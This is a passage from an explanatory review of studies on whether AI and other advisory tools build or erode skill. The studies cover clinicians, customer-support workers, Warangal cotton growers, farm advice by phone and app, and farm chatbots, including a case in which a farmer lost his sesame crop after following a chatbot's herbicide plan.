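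The trial supports the earlier finding that clinicians produce better records with the AI. It did not track first drafts or take the tool away, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that prolonged reliance could still erode skill. They may have been able to check this, because their trial began four days after the first study ended and some clinicians in the control group had probably just lost the tool. Comparing them with colleagues who had never had it would have come close to measuring Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, but Agweyu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. If those clinicians kept what they had learned, the trial also underestimated the benefit of the AI.

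### Support workers during an outage

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) could observe people without their AI. They studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by chat from small American businesses about software for tasks such as payroll. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

The company introduced an AI, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore each suggestion, and they followed 38% of suggestions on average. The developers had trained the AI on past chats, giving extra weight to the best performers' chats. A newcomer therefore saw roughly what a skilled colleague might have written, which is a kind of social learning through software.

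With the AI, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers who had the AI from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, and workers without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

The system occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much load it could take, and almost no chats received suggestions. Customers kept writing in, and the workers had no chance to prepare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during large outages with chats from before the workers had the AI, adjusting for the month and for each worker's time in the job.

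During AI outages, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before the AI arrived. Workers who lost the AI after a month were not much faster than before, but those who lost it after three months were. The third of workers who had followed suggestions most closely in their first month with the AI kept a clear gain, while the third who had followed them least kept none. This pattern would be expected if people learned by trying the suggestions.

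### How far to trust the outage test

Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter while the AI was working, so workers apparently gained more speed without it than with it. This is odd because the AI was supposed to save more time than workers spent reading its suggestions. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance. Customers may also have had easier questions during the outages, in which case the test overstates what workers had learned.

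Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats took, because the company did not record whether each one solved the problem. Speed is a poor measure of atrophy, because accuracy usually declines more and a fast chat can leave the problem unsolved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. The workers with the best previous ratings got lower ratings once they had an AI assistant, and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem.

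The workers also decided how closely to follow the suggestions. Those who followed them may have been keener to learn, or newer to the job and so likely to improve anyway. Workers with less than three months' experience followed 37% of suggestions at first, compared with 30% for those with more than a year. Adjusting for time in the job helps account for differences in experience, but not for differences in keenness to learn.

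Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reads the study as suggesting that inexperienced workers kept what they had learned. That is plausible, since they had gained most from the AI. But the outage test grouped workers by how closely they followed suggestions, not by experience, so it cannot show whether the best workers lost any skill. The best workers are the main concern because they increasingly followed suggestions even though the quality of their work had slipped. An average that includes many improving newcomers could hide a small loss among them.

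Workers also got plenty of practice without the AI's help. Even when it was running normally, it made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats. AccComp's accountants, by contrast, went seven years without doing the calculations themselves.

### Why these workers might have learned

Penda's clinicians made a decision and then received criticism, whereas the support workers saw a good example before they replied. If both groups learned, people can learn from an AI without deciding first, though deciding first may still help. Some students who practised with an AI that gave them answers did worse once they lost it, so a good example is not always enough. Tsipursky suggests that support workers learned because they adapted a reply, saw how the customer reacted and then handled another case, while a student who copies a solution skips that practice. He notes that nobody has tested this explanation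 directly.

Support workers could see within minutes whether a customer was satisfied, while clinicians saw the AI's opinion within seconds but often never found out whether the patient recovered. Clinicians could therefore learn the AI's mistakes along with its good advice. Reviewers in the second trial judged about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. Neither study included farmers, but a farmer using an AI assistant would be more like the clinician, because she gets the advice at once and may wait weeks to see what happens to the crop.

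Inexperience may matter most, because new support workers had a lot to learn and little skill to lose. Their progress is therefore better evidence against never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place) than against atrophy. Korom and colleagues did not report whether Penda's newer clinicians improved more than its more experienced ones.

Neither study varied these conditions at random, so the data cannot show whether the apparent learning depended on the order of decision and advice, the speed of feedback or the workers' inexperience. Giving advice after the decision is therefore not yet a proven design rule. To test it, a trial could give novices and veterans the same AI, show its advice to a random half of each group only after they had decided, and then switch the AI off for everyone.

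## Cotton growers in Warangal who stopped testing seed

Unlike the support workers, a cotton grower waits months to see the result of a choice, and by then pests and rain may have affected the harvest more than the seed did. In Warangal, a district in southern India, growers bought new cotton seed every year but learned very little about which seeds were good. No AI or other machine advised them, so their case shows how a farming community can lose track of what works for other reasons.

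In 2002 India approved Bt cotton, which carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant produce an insecticide against bollworms, a group of caterpillars. Its share of cotton seed sales in Warangal was 1% in 2003, 20% in 2004 and 62% in 2005. In the village of Gudeppad, 90% of farmers' seed choices in 2005 were Bt hybrids, and 83% were a single brand. *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (Stone 2007) found that few farmers had tried the seed on small plots, though Monsanto, which developed the gene technology, said they had done so and seen consistent benefits. Stone, an anthropologist, spent about 45 weeks in the area over six years and surveyed hundreds of households.

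### Why seed was so hard to test

Farmers learn from their own trials (environmental learning) and from other people (social learning), and the two normally support each other. A farmer who harvests 700 kg of cotton from an acre can't tell whether the seed was any good until she hears what her neighbours got. If she copies a neighbour, she assumes that he had some evidence, or that someone he copied did. Copying spreads good seed as long as enough people are testing. But people also copy a respected farmer whether or not he does well with that seed (prestige bias), or choose a seed because many others have chosen it (conformist bias).

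Cotton seed brands in Warangal changed too quickly for farmers to get to know them. The 37 shops that Stone surveyed sold 125 brands between 2003 and 2005. Of the 78 they sold in 2005, only 24 had been on the market since 2003. India started with three Bt seeds and later had more than 1,200, according to Purdue University's *Faced with choice overload*.

Farmers also could not be sure what they were buying. Companies sold identical seed under different names, and a local expert told Stone that Bunny, a favourite in several towns, was the same as four other brands. Packets of the same brand sometimes contained different seeds. Farmers liked new products, so companies renamed seeds that had gone out of fashion. *Cultivating Knowledge* (Flachs 2016), a study of farmers in the district from 2012 to 2014, includes another explanation from a Monsanto manager. When twenty shops on a street all sell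 the same popular product, the manager said, competition cuts their profits and they stop promoting it.

A farmer would have learned little from even a careful test. Across 341 plantings in 2003, yields averaged 7.9 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kg). But pests, rain and irrigation differed so much from field to field that yields of the same brand had a standard deviation of about 3 quintals. An 80% chance of detecting a one-quintal difference between two brands would require around 140 plantings of each. A farmer who grows both side by side needs fewer, since both brands get the same weather, but the median household had only two acres of cotton.

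### Copying people who were copying others

In 2003 a seed company gave a free box of a new brand, Chitra, to a respected farmer in Gudeppad whom Stone calls Nagaraju Reddy. The company then brought other farmers to see his crop. Chitra yielded about 15 quintals an acre, but three of his four other brands yielded about 14, and no visitor could have seen the difference. Chitra was the most popular seed in the village the next year, but it had almost disappeared by 2005. Of the 25 growers who gave a main reason for choosing it in 2004, 16 named Nagaraju.

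Other villages had their own fads, which often stopped at the village boundary. Chitra never caught on in neighbouring Oorugonda, whose farmers had the same soil and climate and used the same shops. The fads did not follow yields either. Ganesh had the highest average yield of any seed in Gudeppad in 2003, but far fewer farmers planted it in 2004. When Stone asked growers why they had chosen a seed, they could rarely say more than "good yield", which *Planting and Performing* describes as a script farmers use to justify their choices.

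In 2005, most villages began following the same fad. One Bt brand accounted for 45% of farmers' choices in the nine villages Stone surveyed. It cost four times as much as ordinary hybrids, and several farmers told him they had picked it because most other people seemed to be buying it. Stone said in WashU's *Genetically modified crops add new layer to Indian farming* that "everyone is copying everyone else, which results in fads, not testing."

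In 2003, before Bt cotton caught on, 59% of seed choices were brands the farmer had never planted. Of the households that tried a new brand, 70% planted it on all their cotton land, and only about 15% planted it on half or less. Farmers in Iowa who first tried hybrid maize in the 20th century had typically planted it on 30% of their maize land. In a comment published with Stone's article, Robert Tripp pointed out that 30% of an Iowa farm was far more land than most of these cotton growers had in total.

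Some farmers still experimented. Flachs found that many planted several brands to compare them but then forgot or ignored the results. One farmer had grown the same seed for at least five years, but gave it up after a friend told him that farmers in a nearby town were getting high yields from another.

It is less certain that Warangal's farmers were ever good at testing cotton seed. Stone had no survey from before hybrids spread in the early 1990s. Elderly farmers remembered replanting a few native cottons without pesticides, which suggests that they once knew their seed well. But they had never had a settled period to learn about hybrids, so part of what Stone calls deskilling may be never-skilling. He defines deskilling as a disruption of continuous learning rather than the loss of a fixed set of skills. Unlike a factory worker whose craft a machine has replaced, the farmer still needs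 the missing skill, because she has to choose seed every year.

### Was copying a mistake?

When testing is expensive and unreliable, copying other growers can be sensible. David Cleveland suggested in his comment that growers were trying to benefit from the experiments of richer, better-informed farmers. Stone replied that larger farmers tried new seeds more often but did not test them more carefully. They tended to plant most or all of their cotton land with something new, so people who copied them were choosing seeds that the larger farmers were still trying out and had not yet found to be good.

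Pierre-Benoit Joly thought the brands might differ so little that farmers had no reason to care which one they planted. Stone disagreed, because a bacterial disease in 2004 had badly damaged some cottons but not others, and fake seed could ruin a whole crop. Flachs's later figures support Joly for ordinary harvests, since the popular brands yielded no more than the others and growers with more experience of a seed did no better with it.

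Fads could still be expensive. In 2012 a rush for four brands caused a shortage, and the state rationed them with permits. Growers without a permit paid about 2,000 rupees on the black market for a packet officially priced at 930. They got no receipt, so they couldn't claim compensation if the seed failed.

Other commentators questioned whether farmers had lost anything worth keeping. Ronald Herring pointed out that Indian cotton yields had been the lowest in the world, so the old skills could not have been very effective. Stephen Brush compared the growers with American maize farmers, who stopped breeding their own seed but learned to handle finance and futures markets. Stone replied that American farmers could give up breeding because they could buy recognisable, consistent seed, which Warangal's farmers could not.

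Tripp proposed that farmers' organisations or universities run trials and publish simple findings, such as which varieties do badly on sandy soil, so that farmers would not each have to experiment alone. This seems the most practical way to deal with the variation in yields, because a trial across many farms can reveal differences that nobody could see on two acres.

### Better harvests without better knowledge

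In *Field versus Farm in Warangal*, Stone (2010) next examined whether farmers were better off with Bt cotton. Many studies had compared early adopters with everyone else, but early adopters tended to be richer and more skilled. Stone instead compared random samples from the same four villages in 2003, when hardly anyone grew Bt cotton, and in 2007, when almost everyone did.

Yields rose by 18%, from 19.7 to 23.3 quintals a hectare, and insecticide sprayings fell by 55%, from 10.4 to 4.7 a season. The two villages with the lowest yields gained most (55% and 60%), while yields fell slightly in the most prosperous village, possibly by chance. The 18% figure probably understates the improvement, because high-yielding Gudeppad supplied 61% of the harvests in the first sample and 33% in the second. With each village weighted equally, yields rose by about 26%.

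Bt cotton may not account for all of the improvement. Yields across the state had begun to recover four years before it arrived, and there were no villages without it for comparison. The fall in spraying is easier to attribute to Bt cotton, which kills bollworms. But sap-sucking insects such as aphids, which the Bt gene does not kill, were becoming a serious problem and accounted for about three-quarters of the sprayings in 2007.

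Farmers' knowledge of seed did not improve in the same way. The favourite brand of 2005 soon fell out of fashion, and in 2008 about 88% of households buying cotton seed chose another, Mallika-Bt, mostly because others were buying it. By then four versions of the Bt technology were on sale, but no farmer or shopkeeper Stone interviewed knew this. *Rhythms of the herd* (Stone, Flachs and Diepenbrock, 2014) examined 11 years of seed choices and found that the herding had intensified. Farmers could have better harvests without knowing more about seed because the seed itself was better.

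### The same farmers knew their rice

If the seed market was to blame, the same people should have learned more about a crop with a calmer market. Most of them also grew rice. Public breeders supplied most of the varieties, which were few and changed slowly, and farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant the next. Flachs compared the two crops between 2012 and 2014:

| Measure | Cotton | Rice |
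|---|---|---|
| Seed choices the farmer had never planted before | 49% | 21% |
| Average experience with a seed | 1.5 years | 4.4 years |
| Average number of different seeds per farmer over three years | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Choices correctly recalled a year later (2013 survey) | 57% | 57% |
| Choices correctly recalled a year later (2014 survey) | 41% | 53% |

Farmers also agreed more about rice than about cotton. Of those who planted the most popular rice variety, 97% said it had thin grains, which fetch a higher price but come from plants more prone to pests. Growers of the most popular cotton disagreed about how large its bolls would be, and 27% said they did not know. But grain thickness is easy to see, and farmers agreed less about how long a rice variety took to ripen. They were also not much better at remembering which rice they had planted than which cotton. The evidence that they had more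 experience with their rice is stronger than the evidence that they knew much more about it.

The comparison shows that these farmers were not simply careless or incapable of learning. It cannot isolate the effect of the seed market, because rice also differs from cotton in other ways. Families eat rice, handle the grain at every stage and can be content with a moderate harvest, whereas they grow cotton only for cash.

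Hybrid rice is a closer comparison because it is the same crop as ordinary rice, but private companies sell it under brand names and farmers do not save the seed. Flachs found that growers had planted hybrids for far fewer years than ordinary rice and knew less about them. Hybrids were newer, which would explain some of this, but the pattern also fits the idea that the market mattered more than the crop.

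Experience in Gujarat, in western India, also suggests that the Bt gene itself was not the cause. Farmers there illegally bred their own Bt cotton seed. Esha Shah, another commentator, reported that they had tried several parent plants over three or four seasons before settling on one. They controlled their seed supply, so they knew what they were planting and could see how it performed.

### From seed brands to machine advice

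Some hybrid-rice growers were already relying on an outside adviser. Companies such as Bayer gave them parent seed, told them how to space, fertilise and spray the crop, and bought back the harvest to sell as hybrid seed. This could pay up to six times as much as growing a common rice variety. But the growers left many decisions to the company and did not know what it did with their crop. One thought it was a fine rice for biryani, and another thought it went into medicine capsules. Farmers could take instructions and still learn, as Flachs also met organic farmers who adapted what advisers had taught them to their own fields.

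A farmer with an AI assistant could have the same trouble judging its advice as Warangal's growers had judging seed. Weather and pests would still make it hard to tell whether a recommendation had worked. If the provider changed the model between seasons, experience with last year's advice might be a poor guide to this year's, much as when different seed is sold under the same name.

Warangal's growers, though, faced too many unreliable products, while people may stop checking an AI assistant because it usually works, as AccComp's accountants did with their program. The cotton study therefore cannot show that good advice makes farmers give up their own trials.

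An AI assistant might even have helped farmers in Warangal by identifying packets that contained the same seed, since brands of the same hybrid share a code number. In his comment, Ian Scoones asked how new information technologies might help get information to farmers. Stone mentioned a new programme that connected cotton growers with experts in Hyderabad over the internet, but doubted that anyone there knew which of the 134 cotton seeds on sale to plant. An AI assistant would have had the same problem unless someone had first run the trials.

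## Farmers advised by telephone and app before chatbots

Cotton growers in Gujarat, like those in Warangal, had to choose from hundreds of kinds of Bt cotton seed, some of them counterfeit. But from 2011, some Gujarat growers could phone an agronomist for free. Economists have evaluated this and similar services in randomised trials, and in several they also tested what farmers knew.

An adviser can tell a farmer to spray today, or teach her to recognise the pest and judge whether spraying is worthwhile. Either may save this year's crop. But if she has only followed instructions, then when the pest comes back and she has nobody to ask, she will be no better able to decide whether to spray.

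### A hotline in Gujarat

Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, studied 1,200 cotton-growing households with mobile phones in 40 villages. They randomly gave 400 households free access to a hotline called Avaaj Otalo. Another 400 got the hotline and a yearly session of about two and a half hours with extension staff, and the remaining 400 got neither. Callers could record a question for an agronomist, who recorded an answer, and could listen to other farmers' questions and answers. Households with the hotline also received a weekly voice message about the weather and their crops. The yearly session made little difference, so the researchers combined the two hotline groups.

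Over two years, nearly 90% of these households called the service, 22 times on average, and 40% asked a question. More than half of the questions were about pests. The average household spent almost seven hours on the service, including the weekly messages, but the heaviest 10% of users accounted for 70% of the time spent calling in.

Farmers with the hotline were 66 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they used information from a mobile phone in their farming decisions, mainly about weather and pests. They did not report using phones more for crop prices, which the hotline didn't cover, so they were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They also relied less on shopkeepers for advice about pesticides. This may have been an improvement, because shopkeepers earn commission. When the researchers checked 36 shops nearby, many shopkeepers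 recommended products that no longer worked against the main pests.

Farmers were also less likely to name their own past experience as their most important source of information when choosing fertiliser, at least for cumin in the first year. This could be an early step towards atrophy, but farmers could name only one source for each decision, so a farmer who switched to naming the phone may have drawn on her experience as much as before.

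The hotline's agronomists also recommended a Bt cotton seed called Vikram, and households with access to the hotline were six percentage points more likely to use it. Spending on seed rose by about 20%. These farmers were following a trained agronomist rather than a neighbour with a free box of seed, but they had no easier way to check whether the seed was better.

The farmers' knowledge hardly changed. At the start, the control group answered only 32% of 44 basic questions about farming correctly. Access to the hotline raised scores by about a third of a question, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8 questions. Other analyses give slightly larger gains, but these are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The effect on the overall measure of seed choice also loses significance after this correction.

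Cole and Fernando call the gains in knowledge modest. *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, states that knowledge did not improve and that the service "functioned in an advisory, rather than educational role". That is slightly too strong, but even the top of the confidence interval is a gain of less than one question in 44.

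After six months, farmers used the hotline less, except around sowing and harvest. Cole and Fernando suggest that the farmers had learned enough to need only seasonal updates. The test results give little support to this idea, and the novelty may have worn off instead.

Some advice seems to have spread. The researchers surveyed 1,114 farmers outside the trial whom participants had named as people they discussed farming with. Farmers named only by households without the hotline lost about 14% of their cotton to pests, and those named only by households with it lost 3.6 percentage points less. But the pesticides used by the second group did not clearly change, so it is uncertain what they had learned.

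### Did harvests improve?

An earlier version of the study, Cole and Fernando's *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* (2016), reported that cumin yields rose by 28%, and that cotton yields rose by 8.6% among households that also received reminder calls. The published paper instead reports no systematic gain in yields or profits. In its main analysis, farmers with the hotline had lower cumin yields than the control group in the first year and higher ones in the second.

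The trial may still have missed a real benefit. It could reliably detect only a rise in cotton yields of at least 11.5%, and Cole and Fernando cite a review of similar services that found an average gain of about 4%.

### Weekly calls in Odisha

*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an improved version of the hotline, called Ama Krushi, among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Cole is on the board of the non-profit that developed it, and two of the other researchers work there. Half of the farmers got access. Most of the advice came in weekly recorded calls, as only 4% of farmers with access submitted a question in the first season. When many farmers asked about the same problem, Ama Krushi sent advice about it to everyone in the area.

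The researchers surveyed the first 5,204 recruits after each of two seasons. After the first season, farmers with access scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on questions about recommended practices, enough to move a typical farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Over both seasons, they reported harvests 4.1% larger than the control group's and yields per hectare 1.7% higher. In areas with too little rain in the second year, they were 21% less likely to lose more than half of their rice. Satellite estimates of yields on their main plots also showed a gain in the first year but not the second.

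The estimated gain in knowledge among farmers in Gujarat was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.15. The two services may therefore have taught farmers the same small amount, which only the larger trial could detect.

Some of Ama Krushi's advice also left farmers with little to work out. When the monsoon was late, the service sent them a message to wait, then sent advice on sowing once enough rain had fallen. This probably saved some seedlings, but a farmer who waits for the advice doesn't have to learn how much rain is enough to sow.

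### Counting leaves in Nepal

Maize growers in the hills of Nepal received a rule they could apply themselves. Many farmers there spread urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, when the maize is waist-high and again when it is shoulder-high. In *Getting the message out* (Giulivi, Harou and colleagues, 2023), farmers learned to time the doses by counting the leaves on five plants picked at random. The first dose was due when at least three of the plants had six fully formed leaves, and the second at ten leaves.

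The trial involved 900 farmers from 60 cooperatives. Giulivi and colleagues randomly assigned ten cooperatives to each of four methods (a smartphone app, in-person training, radio messages or recorded phone calls) and the other 20 to no advice. The app showed the same illustrated slides that the trainers used and included a recording for people who could not read.

After the harvest, farmers assigned to the app scored 7.8 percentage points higher than the control group on an agronomy test. They were also 8.4 points more likely to apply urea at the recommended time. Training raised test scores by a similar amount and correct timing by 13 points. Radio and recorded calls had no significant effect on either.

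Many farmers with the app still had a lot to learn. The control group scored 35% on the six questions about the recommended practices, and the app raised this to about 44%. The app's lead over radio was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the pictures mattered. Farmers also had to meet the project's staff to get the app. The staff gave no training, but the meeting may have made farmers take the advice more seriously.

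### Advice about a farmer's own photographs

In India and Kenya, human agronomists used photographs of farmers' crops to advise them, much as an AI assistant might. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024), in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, tested this service over three seasons in 257 villages. Farmers in half of the villages could get personalised advice every two weeks, based on pictures of their fields, while those in the other half got generic advice for the crop's current stage.

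Personalised advice made no difference to what farmers knew. The two groups' average scores on a six-question test differed by 0.004 points. The groups also knew how to carry out about the same number of recommended practices and used about the same number of recommended technologies. Farmers with personalised advice were no more likely than the others to think that the advice was tailored to their crop.

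In India, this may have been because the advice was rarely personal. Only 10% to 27% of invited farmers enrolled, depending on the crop and season, and fewer than 2% of the personalised messages dealt with a problem shown in a picture. Many of the messages said only that the crop was doing well. But in Kenya, where most maize growers enrolled and about 60% of messages dealt with a specific problem, farmers who received personalised advice still did no better on the knowledge test.

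Both groups received advice, so the trial cannot show whether advice itself teaches farmers anything. Ceballos and colleagues found that farmers who read at least a quarter of their messages knew more than similar farmers who had received no messages or hadn't read them. But farmers who are keen to learn may both read more messages and know more to begin with.

Farmers in the trial visited their main plot about 69 times a season with either kind of advice, which is some reassurance that those who send photographs will not stop walking their fields. However, someone has to go to the field to take a picture, and because both groups received advice, the trial did not measure how often farmers would have gone without it.

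### What might make advice teach

Expressed in standard deviations, the differences in knowledge between farmers who got advice and those who did not were:

| Service | What the test covered | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat hotline | 44 questions on many farming topics | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Odisha weekly calls | Selected rice-growing practices | 0.11 |
| Nepal app | Six questions on the advice given | About 0.35 |
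| Nepal training | The same six questions | About 0.4 |
| Nepal radio | The same six questions | About 0.13 (not significant) |
| Nepal recorded calls | The same six questions | About −0.13 (not significant) |

Farmers may have learned as much from the radio messages in Nepal as from the calls in Odisha, since the estimates are similar and the Nepal trial was much smaller. The app and the training produced the clearest gains.

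The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Farmers with the Nepal app gained about 9 points on the six questions about the advice, but 5.6 points on the full test of 11. This implies a gain of only about two points on the other five. In Gujarat, farmers asked about whatever was troubling them. If one learned to treat wilt and another learned to choose a pesticide, a general test would have detected little of what either learned.

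The content of the advice may matter too. A farmer can use the rule about counting leaves in any field and any year, and can see for herself when it applies, whereas a hotline's answer about one pest attack may not help with the next. J-PAL reviewed 41 randomised evaluations and found that the content of information, how often farmers receive it and the channel it comes through all affect whether they adopt new technologies. Adoption is not quite the same as learning, because a farmer can adopt a seed without knowing why it is better.

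Repetition alone does not seem to be enough for farmers to learn. Households in Gujarat spent almost seven hours on the service for a tiny gain, while farmers in Odisha spent about 27 minutes in their first season. The recorded calls in Nepal included quiz questions that farmers answered on the keypad, but their scores did not improve. Almost all of the farmers in Nepal picked up the first call, but nobody knows how many listened to the end.

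Knowing the reasons for advice could help a farmer recognise when it does not fit her field. None of these trials compared the same advice with and without reasons, so the value of including them is unknown. Farmers in Odisha waited up to a few days for a recorded answer, whereas a farmer with an AI chatbot can ask for the reasons immediately.

### When the advice stops

None of the trials of phone or app services reviewed here withdrew the service and then measured farmers' decisions without it. Giulivi and colleagues tested farmers the same season they received the app, so it is unclear whether they were still counting leaves a year later. The knowledge tests come closest to measuring unassisted performance. In Gujarat, Odisha and Nepal, farmers who got advice did not score significantly lower than those without it. But Gujarat's farmers had little textbook knowledge to lose, and a quiz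 does not test whether farmers can still find and identify a pest in their own fields.

The Gujarat researchers could have run a better test. At the end of the trial, they offered farmers nine-month subscriptions at randomly chosen prices. Farmers offered a high price were more likely to lose the hotline. The researchers could have compared these farmers' decisions the next season with those of control-group farmers offered equally high prices, which would have come close to measuring the skilling effect. Cole and Fernando do not report such a comparison.

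In *Can agricultural extension and input support be discontinued?*, Fishman, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when help ended, though the help was an extension and subsidy programme for women with small farms in Uganda, not a phone service. The programme ended for a randomly chosen group, who kept using the recommended practices and inputs and bought from the market what they had previously bought from the programme's village suppliers. They had either learned something lasting or formed a habit. Habit may be enough to keep up a fixed practice, but it helps little with an unfamiliar pest, and Gujarat's farmers asked about pests more than anything else.

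## Farmers and small traders advised by AI chatbots

An AI chatbot answers within seconds and can explain its reasons, so users might learn more from it than from a telephone hotline, or they might just come to rely on it more easily.

### From a spoken question to an answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, developed with money from the Gates Foundation. It follows one question from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones the service because the rain is late and asks in Swahili when to plant. One model turns her speech into text, and another translates the text into English. The software identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and gets a forecast from an outside provider. A language model then searches a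 collection of farming documents for planting advice that fits the forecast and writes a reply, which the software translates into Swahili and reads aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, because the model retrieves relevant documents before it generates an answer. One of the five services is FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes how an early version worked. Digital Green collected material from sources that experts had vetted, including research papers, training manuals, farming videos and tables of banned chemicals. Software grouped the material into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects had similar numbers. When a farmer asked a question, the system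 rephrased it to take account of the conversation so far and split it into smaller questions. It then found the best-matching passages, ranked them and gave them to a language model to write the answer.

Retrieval lets the model draw on documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. It also lets a service show its sources, as the Maharashtra state government's chatbot MahaVISTAAR does, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). But someone has to find, check and update the documents, which Collis and colleagues describe as laborious. Speech recognition and translation are also weaker in languages for which developers have little data. If speech recognition gets the crop's name wrong, the service will retrieve accurate advice for a different crop, and the reply will sound just as fluent. If an answer depended on five independent steps, each correct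 95% of the time, only about 77% of answers would be free of mistakes.

### What farmers had before

Most countries have only one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* An agent who visited five farms a day for 250 working days would make 1,250 visits a year, or about one per farmer, and that visit would probably not coincide with a pest outbreak.

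*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that government agents in India reach only about 10% of farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. Pesticide and seed dealers fill some of the gap, but like the shopkeepers in Gujarat, they earn money from what they recommend.

How much skill a farmer could lose to a chatbot depends partly on whose advice it replaces. Urmila Devi, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, told the World Bank that "earlier, I had to depend on someone else" when something was wrong with her crop, but now she takes a picture. If she used to do whatever the dealer told her, she was getting little practice at diagnosis and loses little by asking a chatbot instead. But Pethe cites a survey in which only 42% of Indian farm households had technical advice from any source during the main season of 2019. Most of the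 others presumably decided for themselves, so although they may benefit most from a chatbot, they also have the most practice to lose.

Services now report large numbers of users, though they count them in different ways:

| Service | Where | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat, 2024 | Kenya, India, Nigeria and Ethiopia | More than 15,000 users |
| FarmerChat, latest figure | Several countries | More than 1 million farmers |
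| MahaVISTAAR | Maharashtra, India | More than 3 million downloads |
| Virtual Agronomist | Seven African countries | More than 350,000 plots |
| Kisan e-Mitra | India | More than 8.2 million questions |

The figure of a million comes from a Digital Green director quoted in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. Someone who downloads MahaVISTAAR may use it only once. Kisan e-Mitra answers questions about government payments, not crops. Even the largest of these services reaches a small share of the world's farmers, who run more than 570 million farms. But the table leaves out everyone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about farming.

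Some people also get a chatbot's advice second-hand. FarmerChat's early users in Kenya included extension agents and "lead farmers", who each pass information on to 15 to 30 others. A farmer who checks the chatbot's advice with her extension agent may therefore get the chatbot's advice again.

### Ten hectares of sesame

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in eastern China, killed his sesame crop by following an AI app's weed control plan. An early account is 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese outlet Lizhi News. Wu had started using the app a little over a year earlier and asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. At first he only half believed the answers, but they seemed sound, and in time he did what the app advised.

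On 10 July Wu asked the app how to clear the weeds from his rice, then how to control weeds and pests in his sesame. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that he also said he wanted to spray by drone. The app drew up a complete plan with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu mixed them and sprayed the whole field, about 10 hectares. By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. Chinese media put the loss at about 150,000 yuan.

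Farmers use fomesafen to kill broadleaved weeds among soybeans. Sesame is also a broadleaved plant, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* points out. An agricultural technician told Lizhi News that farmers can use the chemical with some other crops, but only if they aim it at the weeds. Spraying it over a whole field would certainly kill the crop.

Wu understandably came to trust the app after a run of good answers, but such a run is weaker evidence than it feels. After 100 good answers in a row, a farmer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of answers are bad, assuming the next question is like the previous ones. Wu's next question was probably riskier than most. Some of the answers he remembered as good may also have been wrong. If the app had told him to fertilise a week too late, he might have lost a little of his harvest and never known why.

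Several checks could have saved the crop. Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI answers might contain errors and should be verified, but Wu had never noticed it. He said that a reminder in the answer itself would have stopped him, although people often think so in hindsight. A nearby pesticide dealer knew that fomesafen was unsuitable for sesame. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) reports that Anhui province also has a free telephone hotline staffed by agricultural experts, and technicians in each township who will visit fields. Wu could therefore have got a free second opinion, unlike many farmers in Kenya or Bihar.

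He could also have sprayed a single strip and waited. This would have given a clear answer within a day, unlike a trial of cotton seed in Warangal.

When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it identified the herbicide fomesafen as the cause. It might have warned him if he had asked beforehand whether anything in the mixture could harm sesame. That is only a guess, because by the time it identified the cause he had told it that the crop was dead, which made the question much easier.

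百姓关注 identifies the app as Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. Doubao's customer service told Lizhi News that the app had no knowledge base of its own and compiled answers from public information online. A service that retrieves vetted documents might have avoided the mistake. The early Indian version of FarmerChat, one such service, covered sesame, but nobody has reported asking it Wu's question.

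Wu's behaviour was a clear case of automation bias but is much weaker evidence of atrophy, because nobody knows whether he would have recognised fomesafen as a danger before he had the app. One incident also can't establish an error rate. Many other farmers may have asked the same app about herbicides that month and got sound advice. Others may have got bad advice that reduced their yields by 5%, which would not make the news.

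### How good is the advice?

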